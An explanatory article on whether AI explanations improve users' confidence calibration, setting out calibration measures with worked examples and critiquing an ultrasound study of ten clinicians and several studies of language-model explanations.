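# Do AI Explanations Calibrate Users' Confidence, or Does Confidence Just Grow with Repetition?

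## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Many AI systems that help people make decisions give an explanation along with each prediction. A system that reads ultrasound scans, for example, may estimate how far along a pregnancy is, then highlight the parts of the image that weighed most in the estimate or show similar older scans. People who see explanations as well as predictions often report more confidence in their own answers, but the reason is usually unclear. They may have learned which cases to be sure about, they may find any explanation reassuring, whatever it contains, or they may just be getting used to the task. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, saw confidence rise among ten clinicians. They suspected that some clinicians were using the explanations to adjust how sure they were, while others may have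 been surer only because they were doing the task for the third time. A participant in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of a prototype scheduling tool, made a similar remark: "by the third time, I was already feeling a little more confident."

Average confidence rises in all of these situations, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Researchers also need to know how often people were right when they were sure and when they were unsure. There are several ways to make that comparison, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same answers.

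### Confidence, reliance and trust

Confidence here means how sure a person says they are that their own answer on a given case is right. Some researchers ask for a rating, such as from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("very confident"), and others ask for a probability. On a yes/no question the probability usually runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who thought their answer less than 50% likely to be right would have picked the other one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants moved a slider left for "less" and right for "more", and its distance from the middle gave their confidence, from 51% to 100%.

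When people use an AI system, it matters which answer their confidence refers to. When the AI acted as an adviser in this experiment, participants stated their confidence in their first answer, before they saw the prediction, and again in their final answer. Someone can be unsure of a first guess but quite sure of the final answer because the AI agreed with the guess. Many systems also display their own confidence figure next to the prediction, which is separate from the user's confidence in either answer.

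Reliance is how far a person's answer moves toward the prediction. For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues measured it with an established formula, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − prediction)

A clinician who first estimates 20 weeks, sees a prediction of 24 and settles on 23 has moved three-quarters of the way to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.75. Ignoring the prediction gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. On yes/no questions, people show reliance by switching to the AI's answer. Li and colleagues counted over-reliance when a participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance when a participant kept a wrong answer even though the AI was right.

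Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since a clinician may distrust a system and still follow it when they have no better evidence for reading a scan. Confidence can differ from both, because a user can follow a prediction while feeling unsure or overrule it while feeling certain.

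The word "calibration" can be confusing because it is used for both a person's trust in an AI and their confidence in their own answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, groups 11 of its 57 studies under "trust calibration" because clinicians' trust in them was in line with the AI's competence. A user might know that a system is right 80% of the time and still be far too sure of the answers they give after consulting it.

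### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their answers that are right at each level of confidence equals that level. For example, 80% of the answers they are 80% sure about should be right. They are overconfident if only 70% are right and underconfident if 95% are.

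A single answer can't show that someone is badly calibrated. People who are 70% sure should be wrong three times in ten, so one wrong answer is consistent with good calibration. But someone who is 70% sure of each of 10,000 unrelated statements, only 25 of which are true, is badly calibrated. To measure calibration, a researcher collects many answers to questions with known solutions and groups them by stated confidence (60–69%, 70–79% and so on). The researcher then plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence, which gives a calibration curve. The curve follows the diagonal if the person is calibrated and falls below it if the person is overconfident.

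Most people are overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarized early experiments showing that people are right more often when they are surer, but not by nearly enough, and that overconfidence is the main departure from calibration. Weather forecasters were an exception in the 1976 review, perhaps because they had spent years attaching probabilities to forecasts and seeing the outcomes. In a survey by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, respondents who were 100% sure were still wrong 15% of the time, and overconfident respondents outnumbered underconfident ones by almost five to one. So when a study of AI users reports a rise in confidence, that rise made their calibration worse if they were already too sure and their answers did not improve.

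Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call it metacognitive sensitivity and stress that researchers often confuse it with bias, the general tendency to give high or low ratings. To show how discrimination can differ from calibration, they imagine someone who gets 60% of answers right and is 90% sure of every right answer and 80% sure of every wrong one. This person's discrimination is perfect because the ratings identify every mistake, but their calibration is very poor because every answer they are 80% sure of is wrong.

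Someone who gets 70% of questions right and rates their confidence at 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings are useless for finding the mistakes.

Of these faults, only poor calibration is easy to repair. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that an AI system's calibration can often be improved afterward by mapping its confidence scores onto new values, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. The same is true of people. A supervisor could make the imaginary person's ratings flawless by converting 90% to 100% and 80% to 0%. But if someone says "70%" every time, no conversion can separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

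When people say that explanations help users "calibrate their confidence", they often mean that users learn which cases to be sure about and which to doubt. In the terms used here, that is mostly an improvement in discrimination.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share right

A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The Behavioural Insights Team scored its respondents this way. This measure's weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel, so a person who is far too sure of half their answers and far too unsure of the other half can score zero.

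Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids most of the cancelling by comparing confidence and accuracy at each level separately:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in confidence group k, aₖ is the share of those that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. A perfect score is zero. Machine-learning researchers use ECE to test AI models, and Li and colleagues applied it to people, with four confidence groups of equal width. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an earlier "mean absolute discrepancy score," proposed by Adams and Adams in 1961, which also averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

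ECE has two drawbacks. First, it depends on how the researcher draws the groups, as *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* notes for medical AI, and very wide groups again let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Second, it doesn't measure discrimination, a point *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* makes about calibration errors in general. Someone who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time gets a perfect ECE of 0, even though their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

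The Brier score covers both properties in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

For each answer i, fᵢ is the stated probability of being right, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower Brier score is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score gives people no incentive to misstate their confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the person states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

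The Brier score also splits into three parts, as Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier = a(1 − a) + Σₖ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)²

The first part depends only on a, the overall share of right answers. The middle part measures miscalibration as ECE does, but it squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values. The last part, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so it reflects discrimination, and higher is better. Fleming and Lau describe resolution in words as the variance of the probability assessments, but their formula, like the one above, uses the variance of accuracy across levels. The distinction matters for studies of explanations because people can spread out their ratings without being right more often at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

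The last measure covers only discrimination. For each confidence level, a researcher calculates the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at that level or above. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers explain that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly.

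### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 100 yes/no questions with help from an AI system and gets 70 right. At the start, the person is 70% confident in every answer. Overconfidence and ECE are both 0. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The AUC is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence.

The person then answers another 100 questions, this time with explanations. Suppose that 70 answers are right again, so that only confidence can change.

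In case A, confidence rises to 80% on every answer. The person is now overconfident by 10 percentage points, and the Brier score worsens slightly to 0.22. Confidence is still the same on right and wrong answers. Pure reassurance would produce these numbers, but so could getting comfortable with the task.

In case B, the person becomes 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% sure of the other 50, of which 25 are right. Average confidence is still 70%. ECE is 0, since the share of right answers matches the stated confidence at both levels. The Brier score improves to 0.17 because the person has learned which answers to be more sure about.

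In case C, the person is again 90% sure of 50 answers and 50% sure of the other 50, but 35 answers in each half are right. The person now trusts some answers more than others, but those answers are no more likely to be right. ECE is 0.20 and the Brier score is 0.25, the worst of the four.

| | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
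| Start: all at 70% | 70% | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| A: all at 80% | 80% | 70 | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| B: half at 90% (45 right), half at 50% (25 right) | 70% | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C: half at 90% (35 right), half at 50% (35 right) | 70% | 70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Cases B and C have the same average confidence and spread, and charts of their confidence ratings would look identical. The only way to tell useful knowledge from noise is to look at how many answers were right at each confidence level.

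A rise in confidence, a wider spread of confidence and better calibration are therefore three separate findings. In case A confidence rose but its spread did not widen, while in cases B and C the spread widened with no rise in confidence. Calibration in case B was perfect before and after, but discrimination improved.

The example also shows how easily a measure can miss a problem. The simple overconfidence score is 0 in case C, so a researcher who used only that score would conclude that the user is well calibrated. ECE would also be 0 if the researcher put all answers between 50% and 100% into one group, because the average confidence and the share of right answers in that group are both 70%. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes an even coarser method, in which psychologists ask people afterwards what percentage of the questions they think they got right. This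 method could miss the problem too, because the person in case C could correctly answer "70%".

A rise in confidence can improve calibration. If the person had started out 60% confident in every answer, with the same 70 right, a rise to 70% would have corrected the underconfidence and improved the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21. Accuracy may also change. If explanations helped the person get 80 answers right, 80% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16.

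Pooling answers from several people can also make discrimination look better than it is for any one of them. Calibration is basically a property of individuals, as Lichtenstein and colleagues observe, although researchers often pool people's answers to get enough data. Suppose the numbers in case B came from two people with 50 answers each: an expert who is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and a novice who is always 50% sure and right half the time. The pooled AUC would still be 0.74, even though neither person could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. So researchers who want to know whether explanations teach people when to be sure should calculate discrimination for each person separately.

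Researchers cannot tell from these measures alone what caused a change. They also need a suitable comparison group or a regression model that separates the effect of explanations from the effect of practice.

### What a rating from 1 to 5 can show

Many studies of AI users collect ratings from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities. These ratings are enough to measure discrimination, because the AUC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the person in cases B and C had answered "4" instead of 90% and "2" instead of 50%, the AUC would still be 0.74 in case B and 0.5 in case C. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, for example, used participants' wagers on a 5-point scale as the confidence levels for the curve.

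Such a scale cannot measure calibration in the strict sense. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, while a probability of 0.7 can be compared with how often the person is right. Suppose that average ratings rise from 3 to 4 and accuracy stays at 70%. If participants used 3 to mean 70% and 4 to mean 80%, they have become overconfident, as in case A. If they used 3 to mean 60% and 4 to mean 70%, they have stopped being underconfident. The ratings are the same either way. Treating 1 as 0% and 5 as 100% would not solve this, because participants were not told to use the scale that way. Two people may use the same number differently, and one person's use of the scale may drift during a study.

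Calibration is also difficult to measure when the answer is a number, such as the age of a fetus in days, because almost no estimate is exactly right. A researcher can count any estimate within a set tolerance as right, though the choice of tolerance is somewhat arbitrary. Another option is to ask people for a range. Ranges that are supposed to contain the true value 98% of the time should miss it only 2% of the time, but in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people's ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

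### How many answers the measures need

Calibration is a long-run property, but experiments are short. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers at 80% confidence, eight will be right on average, but luck alone will typically move the share of right answers about 10 percentage points above or below 80%. When there are few answers at each confidence level, ECE makes people look worse calibrated than they are, because it counts gaps in both directions as errors.

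The choice of questions can distort the results too. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a small set may happen to contain several questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, which makes good calibration impossible. Researchers who study AI users often choose cases by hand so that the AI makes a fixed number of mistakes. If they include more mistakes than users have reason to expect, users will look overconfident for the same reason.

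Discrimination is even harder to measure. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. The AUC rose sharply when the task got easier. It also tended to rise when people were more confident overall, although in theory it should not. Good AI predictions make a task easier, so a higher AUC with AI help than without it does not prove that people have become better at spotting their own mistakes. Comparing predictions alone with predictions plus explanations is safer, provided accuracy is about the same in both.

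One common remedy is to divide a person's discrimination by the discrimination that an ideal judge of their own answers would show at the same accuracy. Rahnev found that these ratios depend much less on how hard the task is. But studies that use them to compare individuals need at least 100 answers per person. With 100 answers, scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions had an average correlation of 0.86 across the 17 measures, compared with only 0.42 with 50 answers.

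Average confidence, by contrast, can be measured reliably with few questions. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024) used a smartphone game in which people judged which of two images contained more dots. People's average confidence was very stable from one session to the next, even when each session had only 40 questions. In a smaller experiment with the same game, the researchers split each person's answers into two halves of 40. The correlation between the halves was 0.91 for average confidence but only 0.04 for the discrimination ratio. A study with a few dozen cases per person can therefore detect a small rise in average confidence fairly easily, but it may well miss a real improvement in people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

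## A study of ten clinicians that left both readings open

The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2025, shows how hard it can be to explain a rise in confidence. The researchers suggested that some of the ten clinicians had learned when to be sure and that the rest were just used to the task. Both suggestions are plausible, but the published results don't establish either one.

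### Three rounds with the same images

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, estimated gestational age (how far along a pregnancy is) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally take measurements such as head circumference and compare them with a growth chart, but in this study the participants had to judge by eye. Although they were as well qualified as anyone, the researchers point out that nobody is trained to do it this way.

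The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart, which everyone completed in the same order. In stage 1, the clinicians worked alone. They estimated the age, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and marked the parts of the image they found most useful. In stage 2, they also saw an AI model's prediction. In stage 3, they saw the same prediction with an explanation. Each stage had 65 images, spread roughly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks.

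The clinicians saw the same 65 images at each stage. The supplement by Nicolson and colleagues gives 65 as the total for the whole study, and the weight of advice only makes sense if a person estimates the same image with and without help. So by stage 3, the clinicians were seeing every image for the third time and every prediction for the second. They could have become more comfortable with these images as well as with the task.

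### How "this looks like that" explanations work

The model was a modified version of ProtoPNet, a type of neural network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. This is meant to resemble how a clinician might reason that a fetus is about 30 weeks because it looks like another 30-week fetus.

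The network makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It divides the new image into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each of the 49 patches with a list of 128 numbers.
2. It compares every patch with a set of "prototypes". Each prototype is a patch from a training image, described in the same way, so a person can look at the original picture.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity score of the patch that matches best.
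4. It multiplies these scores by weights learned in training and adds them up for each possible age range.

As a formula, the last step is:

score for age range k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ × sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the best similarity score for prototype j, and wₖⱼ is how much that prototype counts toward age range k. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes for the original network.

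ProtoPNet predicts categories, so Nicolson and colleagues divided pregnancy into 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks long. They also let one prototype count toward several ranges, because fetuses of similar ages look alike. After they removed the weakest weights, 34 prototypes remained. For each prediction, the clinicians saw the four prototypes that contributed most. Together, these four accounted for almost 80% of the winning score on average.

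In *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues describe a screen with one row per prototype and the most influential at the top. Each row showed a training image and the new image, both with a heatmap and a box around the matching region. They had already tried this kind of display in a pilot with one clinician. In the main study, they told the clinicians how to read the display but not how to use it in their estimates.

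A clinician could use such a display to decide how much to trust the prediction, by checking whether the matching regions really look alike. But the network measures similarity between lists of numbers, and a sonographer may not see the resemblance. One participant complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another couldn't understand why some examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy, which may have happened because prototypes could count toward several age ranges.

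### What changed between the stages

The predictions helped a lot, while the explanations made little difference on average.

| | Stage 1: alone | Stage 2: predictions | Stage 3: predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
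| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's own average error on these images was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. Between stages 2 and 3, the only significant change in the table is the rise in confidence (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values for the changes in error (0.6), weight of advice (0.58) and trust (0.45) were all well above that.

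With only ten clinicians, a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. Nicolson and colleagues compared errors with a test meant for two separate groups. A paired test, which compares each clinician with themselves, gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days, so explanations might have helped considerably or done slight harm.

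Individual results also varied widely around the average. Six clinicians became more accurate in stage 3, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The two who improved most seem to have done so in different ways. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%. The other agreed on only 37% in stage 3, up from 29%, and wrote that the algorithm had shown them where to look.

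A third clinician got worse by 4.4 days and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This person chose not to reveal the predictions, and their agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, so their stage 3 results are weak evidence of how people perform when they use predictions and explanations together.

### Two groups, two readings

After stage 3, the researchers asked the clinicians whether the explanations had helped. Four found them helpful and six did not. Compared with stage 2, the four gave more 2s and 4s and fewer 3s, while the other six changed little and still mostly gave 3s.

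Nicolson and colleagues inferred that the first group "were using them to calibrate their confidence". They wrote that the others may have been more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

This hypothesis is reasonable because practice alone might raise ratings, whereas someone who uses explanations to tell good predictions from bad ones should become surer about some images and less sure about others. The clinicians who found the explanations more helpful also tended to improve more in stage 3 (a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error, p = 0.014). The researchers concluded that participants knew when explanations were helping them.

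That correlation is less convincing given how many factors the researchers tested. The supplement lists 47 that they tested against the change in error, including age, experience and answers to many questions about trust. Three had p-values below 0.05, and about two would be expected by chance if none of the factors mattered. The researchers don't mention correcting for the number of tests. All three were opinions about the explanations, which could mean that the pattern is real. But people who liked the explanations would tend to agree with all three statements, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

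### The ratings began to spread before the explanations appeared

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, charts the number of ratings in each group. The chart does not label the smallest bars, but the totals show how large they could be.

| Group | Rating | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found explanations helpful (4 people, 260 ratings per stage) | 2 | 5 or fewer | 31 | 41 |
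| | 3 | 171 | 101 | 65 |
| | 4 | 84 | 120 | 151 |
| Did not (6 people, 390 ratings per stage) | 2 | 47 | 9 or fewer | 8 or fewer |
| | 3 | 250 | 256 | 243 |
| | 4 | 86 | 125 | 139 |

The four clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave 106 fewer 3s in stage 3 than in stage 1. Of that drop, 70 came in stage 2, before they had seen any explanations. The number of 2s also rose much more from stage 1 to stage 2 than from stage 2 to stage 3. Whatever the cause, these clinicians spread out their ratings mostly in stage 2, when they got predictions and did the task a second time.

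The explanations may still have had some effect. In stage 3, the four gave 36 fewer 3s, while the other six gave only 13 fewer despite having more ratings. But the four were already the ones moving away from the middle of the scale, and they may simply have continued. Most of the movement in stage 3 was also upward, with 31 more 4s and only 10 more 2s, so it looks partly like an ordinary rise in confidence.

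The six clinicians who didn't find the explanations helpful gave 14 more 4s in stage 3, which fits the idea that they were getting used to the task. But it doesn't rule out reassurance, because an explanation might make people feel surer even if they later say it didn't help.

### The tests do not show that the groups diverged

The researchers supported their reading by comparing the two groups' ratings at each stage. The difference was significant in stage 3 (p = 0.021) but not in stage 2 (p = 0.099). This doesn't show that the explanations drove the groups apart, because the two p-values correspond to similar differences, about 2.3 and 1.7 standard errors. To show that the gap grew, the researchers would have to measure how much each person's ratings changed between the two stages and compare those changes across the groups, but they don't report such a test.

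The Mann–Whitney U test they used is also a poor fit for the claim, because it checks whether one group's ratings tend to be higher than the other's, not whether they are more spread out. If one group gave only 3s and the other gave equal numbers of 2s and 4s, the test would find no difference. The significant result in stage 3 probably reflects the helpful group's larger share of 4s, which made up 58% of its ratings compared with 36% in the other group. This is evidence that the helpful group was more confident, not that it used confidence more selectively.

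Another problem is that the clinicians sorted themselves into groups after stage 3. Someone who finished the study feeling sure of their answers, for whatever reason, might well have partly credited the explanations. Their confidence would then have influenced which group they chose, rather than the other way around.

The groups may also have differed before the explanations appeared. After stage 2, the four clinicians who later found explanations helpful rated the model's estimates as less accurate than the other six did (3.25 against 4.17 out of 5, p = 0.067). Clinicians who doubted the predictions may have had more reason to vary their confidence from image to image, and more interest in an explanation. The difference in ratings wasn't significant, but with groups of four and six, only a very large difference would have been.

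### Nobody compared confidence with error

Even if the explanations did cause the wider spread, that would not amount to calibration unless the clinicians made smaller errors when they were more confident. The researchers had a confidence rating and an error for every image, so they could have checked this by calculating each clinician's average error on images rated 2, 3 and 4. If explanations taught people when to be sure, the drop in error from low to high ratings should be larger in stage 3 than in stage 2. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes this analysis. The supplement does report a search for factors that predict changes in average error, but a person's average error can fall without them getting better at spotting bad estimates.

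Nicolson and colleagues note that the consent forms don't allow them to share the study data, so other researchers can't easily run the check. It would also be imprecise for any one person, since 65 answers per stage are too few to measure discrimination well. Still, it would address the claim directly, unlike a count of 2s and 4s.

### How much ten people can show

The rise in confidence is less certain than the p-values suggest. Nicolson and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001 for the increase between stages 1 and 2, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between paired measurements. With ten people, this test can't produce a two-sided p-value below about 0.002, even if all ten become more confident. The researchers must therefore have treated the 650 pairs of ratings as independent.

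The 650 ratings are not independent, because each clinician gave 65 of them. A clinician who feels more relaxed in stage 3 may rate dozens of images a point higher, and the test treats each of those ratings as independent evidence. The rise from 3.33 to 3.39 adds up to about 39 points across the 650 ratings, so one clinician who rated 39 images a point higher could have produced all of it. Averaging each clinician's ratings first would show whether most of the group shared the rise, but the paper doesn't give those averages.

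This also complicates one of the study's main findings, that explanations raised confidence without significantly changing reliance. The researchers used ten people's averages to test reliance but hundreds of individual ratings to test confidence, so they were far more likely to get a significant result for confidence.

The researchers acknowledge that ten participants are too few to generalize from, that sonographers may respond differently from radiologists or emergency physicians, and that none of the participants was an expert in estimating age by eye. They had hoped for 30 sonographers, according to the report on the pilot. Nicolson also writes in the thesis that ten people were enough to show a range of reactions but not to determine why some found the explanations useful.

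The clinicians also had little time to get used to the explanations. None had used heatmaps to analyze images before, and they saw this display in only one of the three stages. The paper describes no feedback on their estimates, and without feedback they would have had little chance to learn which kinds of match went with accurate predictions. In practice, a clinician might use such a tool for months or years. The researchers recommend longer studies, with repeated use and possibly training, to find out whether clinicians get better at using explanations or adjust how much they trust the model.

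## The case that explanations help people judge when to be sure

There is a sound argument that explanations can teach people when to be sure, and Nicolson and colleagues suspected that explanations had done this for the clinicians who found them helpful. Someone who sees only a prediction must rely mostly on the system's overall record. If the system is right 80% of the time and the user can't judge the case alone, they should be 80% sure every time. An explanation can add evidence about the particular case. A sonographer should become less confident if a heatmap highlights the wrong structure, and more confident if they check a stated reason against the scan and find it true.

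### How far an explanation should move confidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right size of the change:

odds that the prediction is right, after = odds before × (R / W)

R is the share of right predictions that come with this kind of explanation, and W is the share of wrong predictions that do.

Suppose a system reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. Its heatmap lands on the wrong structure for 8 of the 80 right predictions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. R is then 0.1 and W is 0.4, so a misplaced heatmap cuts the odds that a prediction is right from 4:1 to 1:1. The user should be 50% sure of those 16 predictions. On the other 84 scans, where the heatmap is on the right structure, 72 predictions are right, so the user should be 86% sure.

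A user who follows the heatmaps in this way does better than one who is always 80% sure. The AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.14, but average confidence is still 80%. Evidence that raises a calibrated person's confidence in some cases has to lower it in others, unless they also start giving more right answers. The user could do that here by reading the 16 doubtful scans themselves. If they got 12 of those right instead of the system's 8, the total number of right answers would rise to 84, and average confidence should rise with it.

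So this view predicts that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers will widen.

### What the argument needs

Explanations can help people judge when to be sure only if they differ between right and wrong predictions and users can see the difference. If misplaced heatmaps were equally common among right and wrong predictions, R/W would be 1, and seeing one shouldn't change anyone's confidence. Users also have to know where a heatmap should be to learn anything from it.

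Even experts can struggle to tell from a heatmap what a system relied on. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interpretability gap", in which a heatmap marks where the system found something important but not what it found. Suppose the heatmap marks the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system relied on it, and may be crediting the system with their own reasoning. The system may have relied on something else in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgical pen mark, that happened to appear with melanoma in its training images.

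Written reasons avoid that gap, but a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Asking for arguments on both sides might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five displays. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right.

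People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and, according to the published accuracy figures, rejected about 47% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% and rejected 53%. Those who saw only the arguments in favor accepted more right answers (75%) but rejected fewer wrong ones (42%). The researchers concluded that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The pattern fits the argument well, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a six-point difference. People who saw the AI's full reasoning were also as accurate overall (60.4%) as those who saw both sides.

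The choice of participants in this experiment suggests that explanations are most useful to people who know enough about the subject to judge them but can't solve the problem themselves. Explanations should therefore help most when checking an argument is easier than coming up with one. Logic questions are likely to meet this condition. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, recorded 72.5% accuracy on law-school admission test questions with a language model's explanations, against 48.5% with predictions alone.

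### What people learn from a language model's explanations

The most detailed measurements of calibration and discrimination come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The study compared the probability that a language model internally assigned to an answer with the probability that people assigned to the same answer after reading the model's explanation. Participants never saw the model's probability.

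In the two main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. The answers came from three models that are now well out of date: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions so that each model's confidence was very high for some answers and low for others. Participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right, which is not quite the same as confidence in their own answers. The two were probably close, though, since participants who then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

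In the first experiment, people read the model's default explanations. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations of varying length that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The last column of the table covers only cases where this wording matched the model's actual confidence. Each cell gives the ECE, where lower is better, and then the AUC, where higher is better.

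| Model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

People who read the default explanations were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although each model's internal probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also far too sure that the model was right.

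Longer explanations made people surer of right and wrong answers alike. The longest typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, while the shortest version gave no reasons, just a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after the bare sentence. But their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

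This is strong evidence against the argument for these users and explanations, but neither the users nor the explanations met the argument's conditions. Few participants knew enough to check the reasons. With GPT-3.5's help, participants got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right, while the model got 52%. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not clearly better at judging the answers, although self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to who could have checked them.

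The explanations were also poor evidence, because the models wrote them to fit a requested level of confidence. For the low-confidence version, the researchers told the model to explain why it was *not* sure of its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but when told to be unsure, it argued mistakenly that their velocities might differ. Checking reasons like these would reveal little about whether the answer was right.

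### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People's discrimination rose for all three models in the table's last column. This looks like the strongest evidence for explanations, but no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence. In the second experiment, each person saw "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" on different questions, regardless of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when its internal probability was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%.

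The researchers picked these cutoffs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the results look better. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gain in AUC is only a little over half as large as with the chosen cutoffs. On the other hand, people who used a consistently honest system over time might learn to rely on its wording more than these participants did.

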